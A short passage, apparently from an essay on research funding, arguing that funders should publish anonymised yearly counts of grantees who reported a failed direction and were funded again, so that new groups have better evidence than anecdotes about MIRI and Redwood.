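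New groups would benefit least, since they have no record to show that one failure was unusual. They also have the most reason to doubt a funder's assurances. A funder could help them by publishing each year, without naming anyone, how many grantees reported that a direction had failed and how many of those it later funded again. If 15 grantees had reported a failure and ten had been funded again, a nervous director would have better evidence than the stories of MIRI and Redwood.
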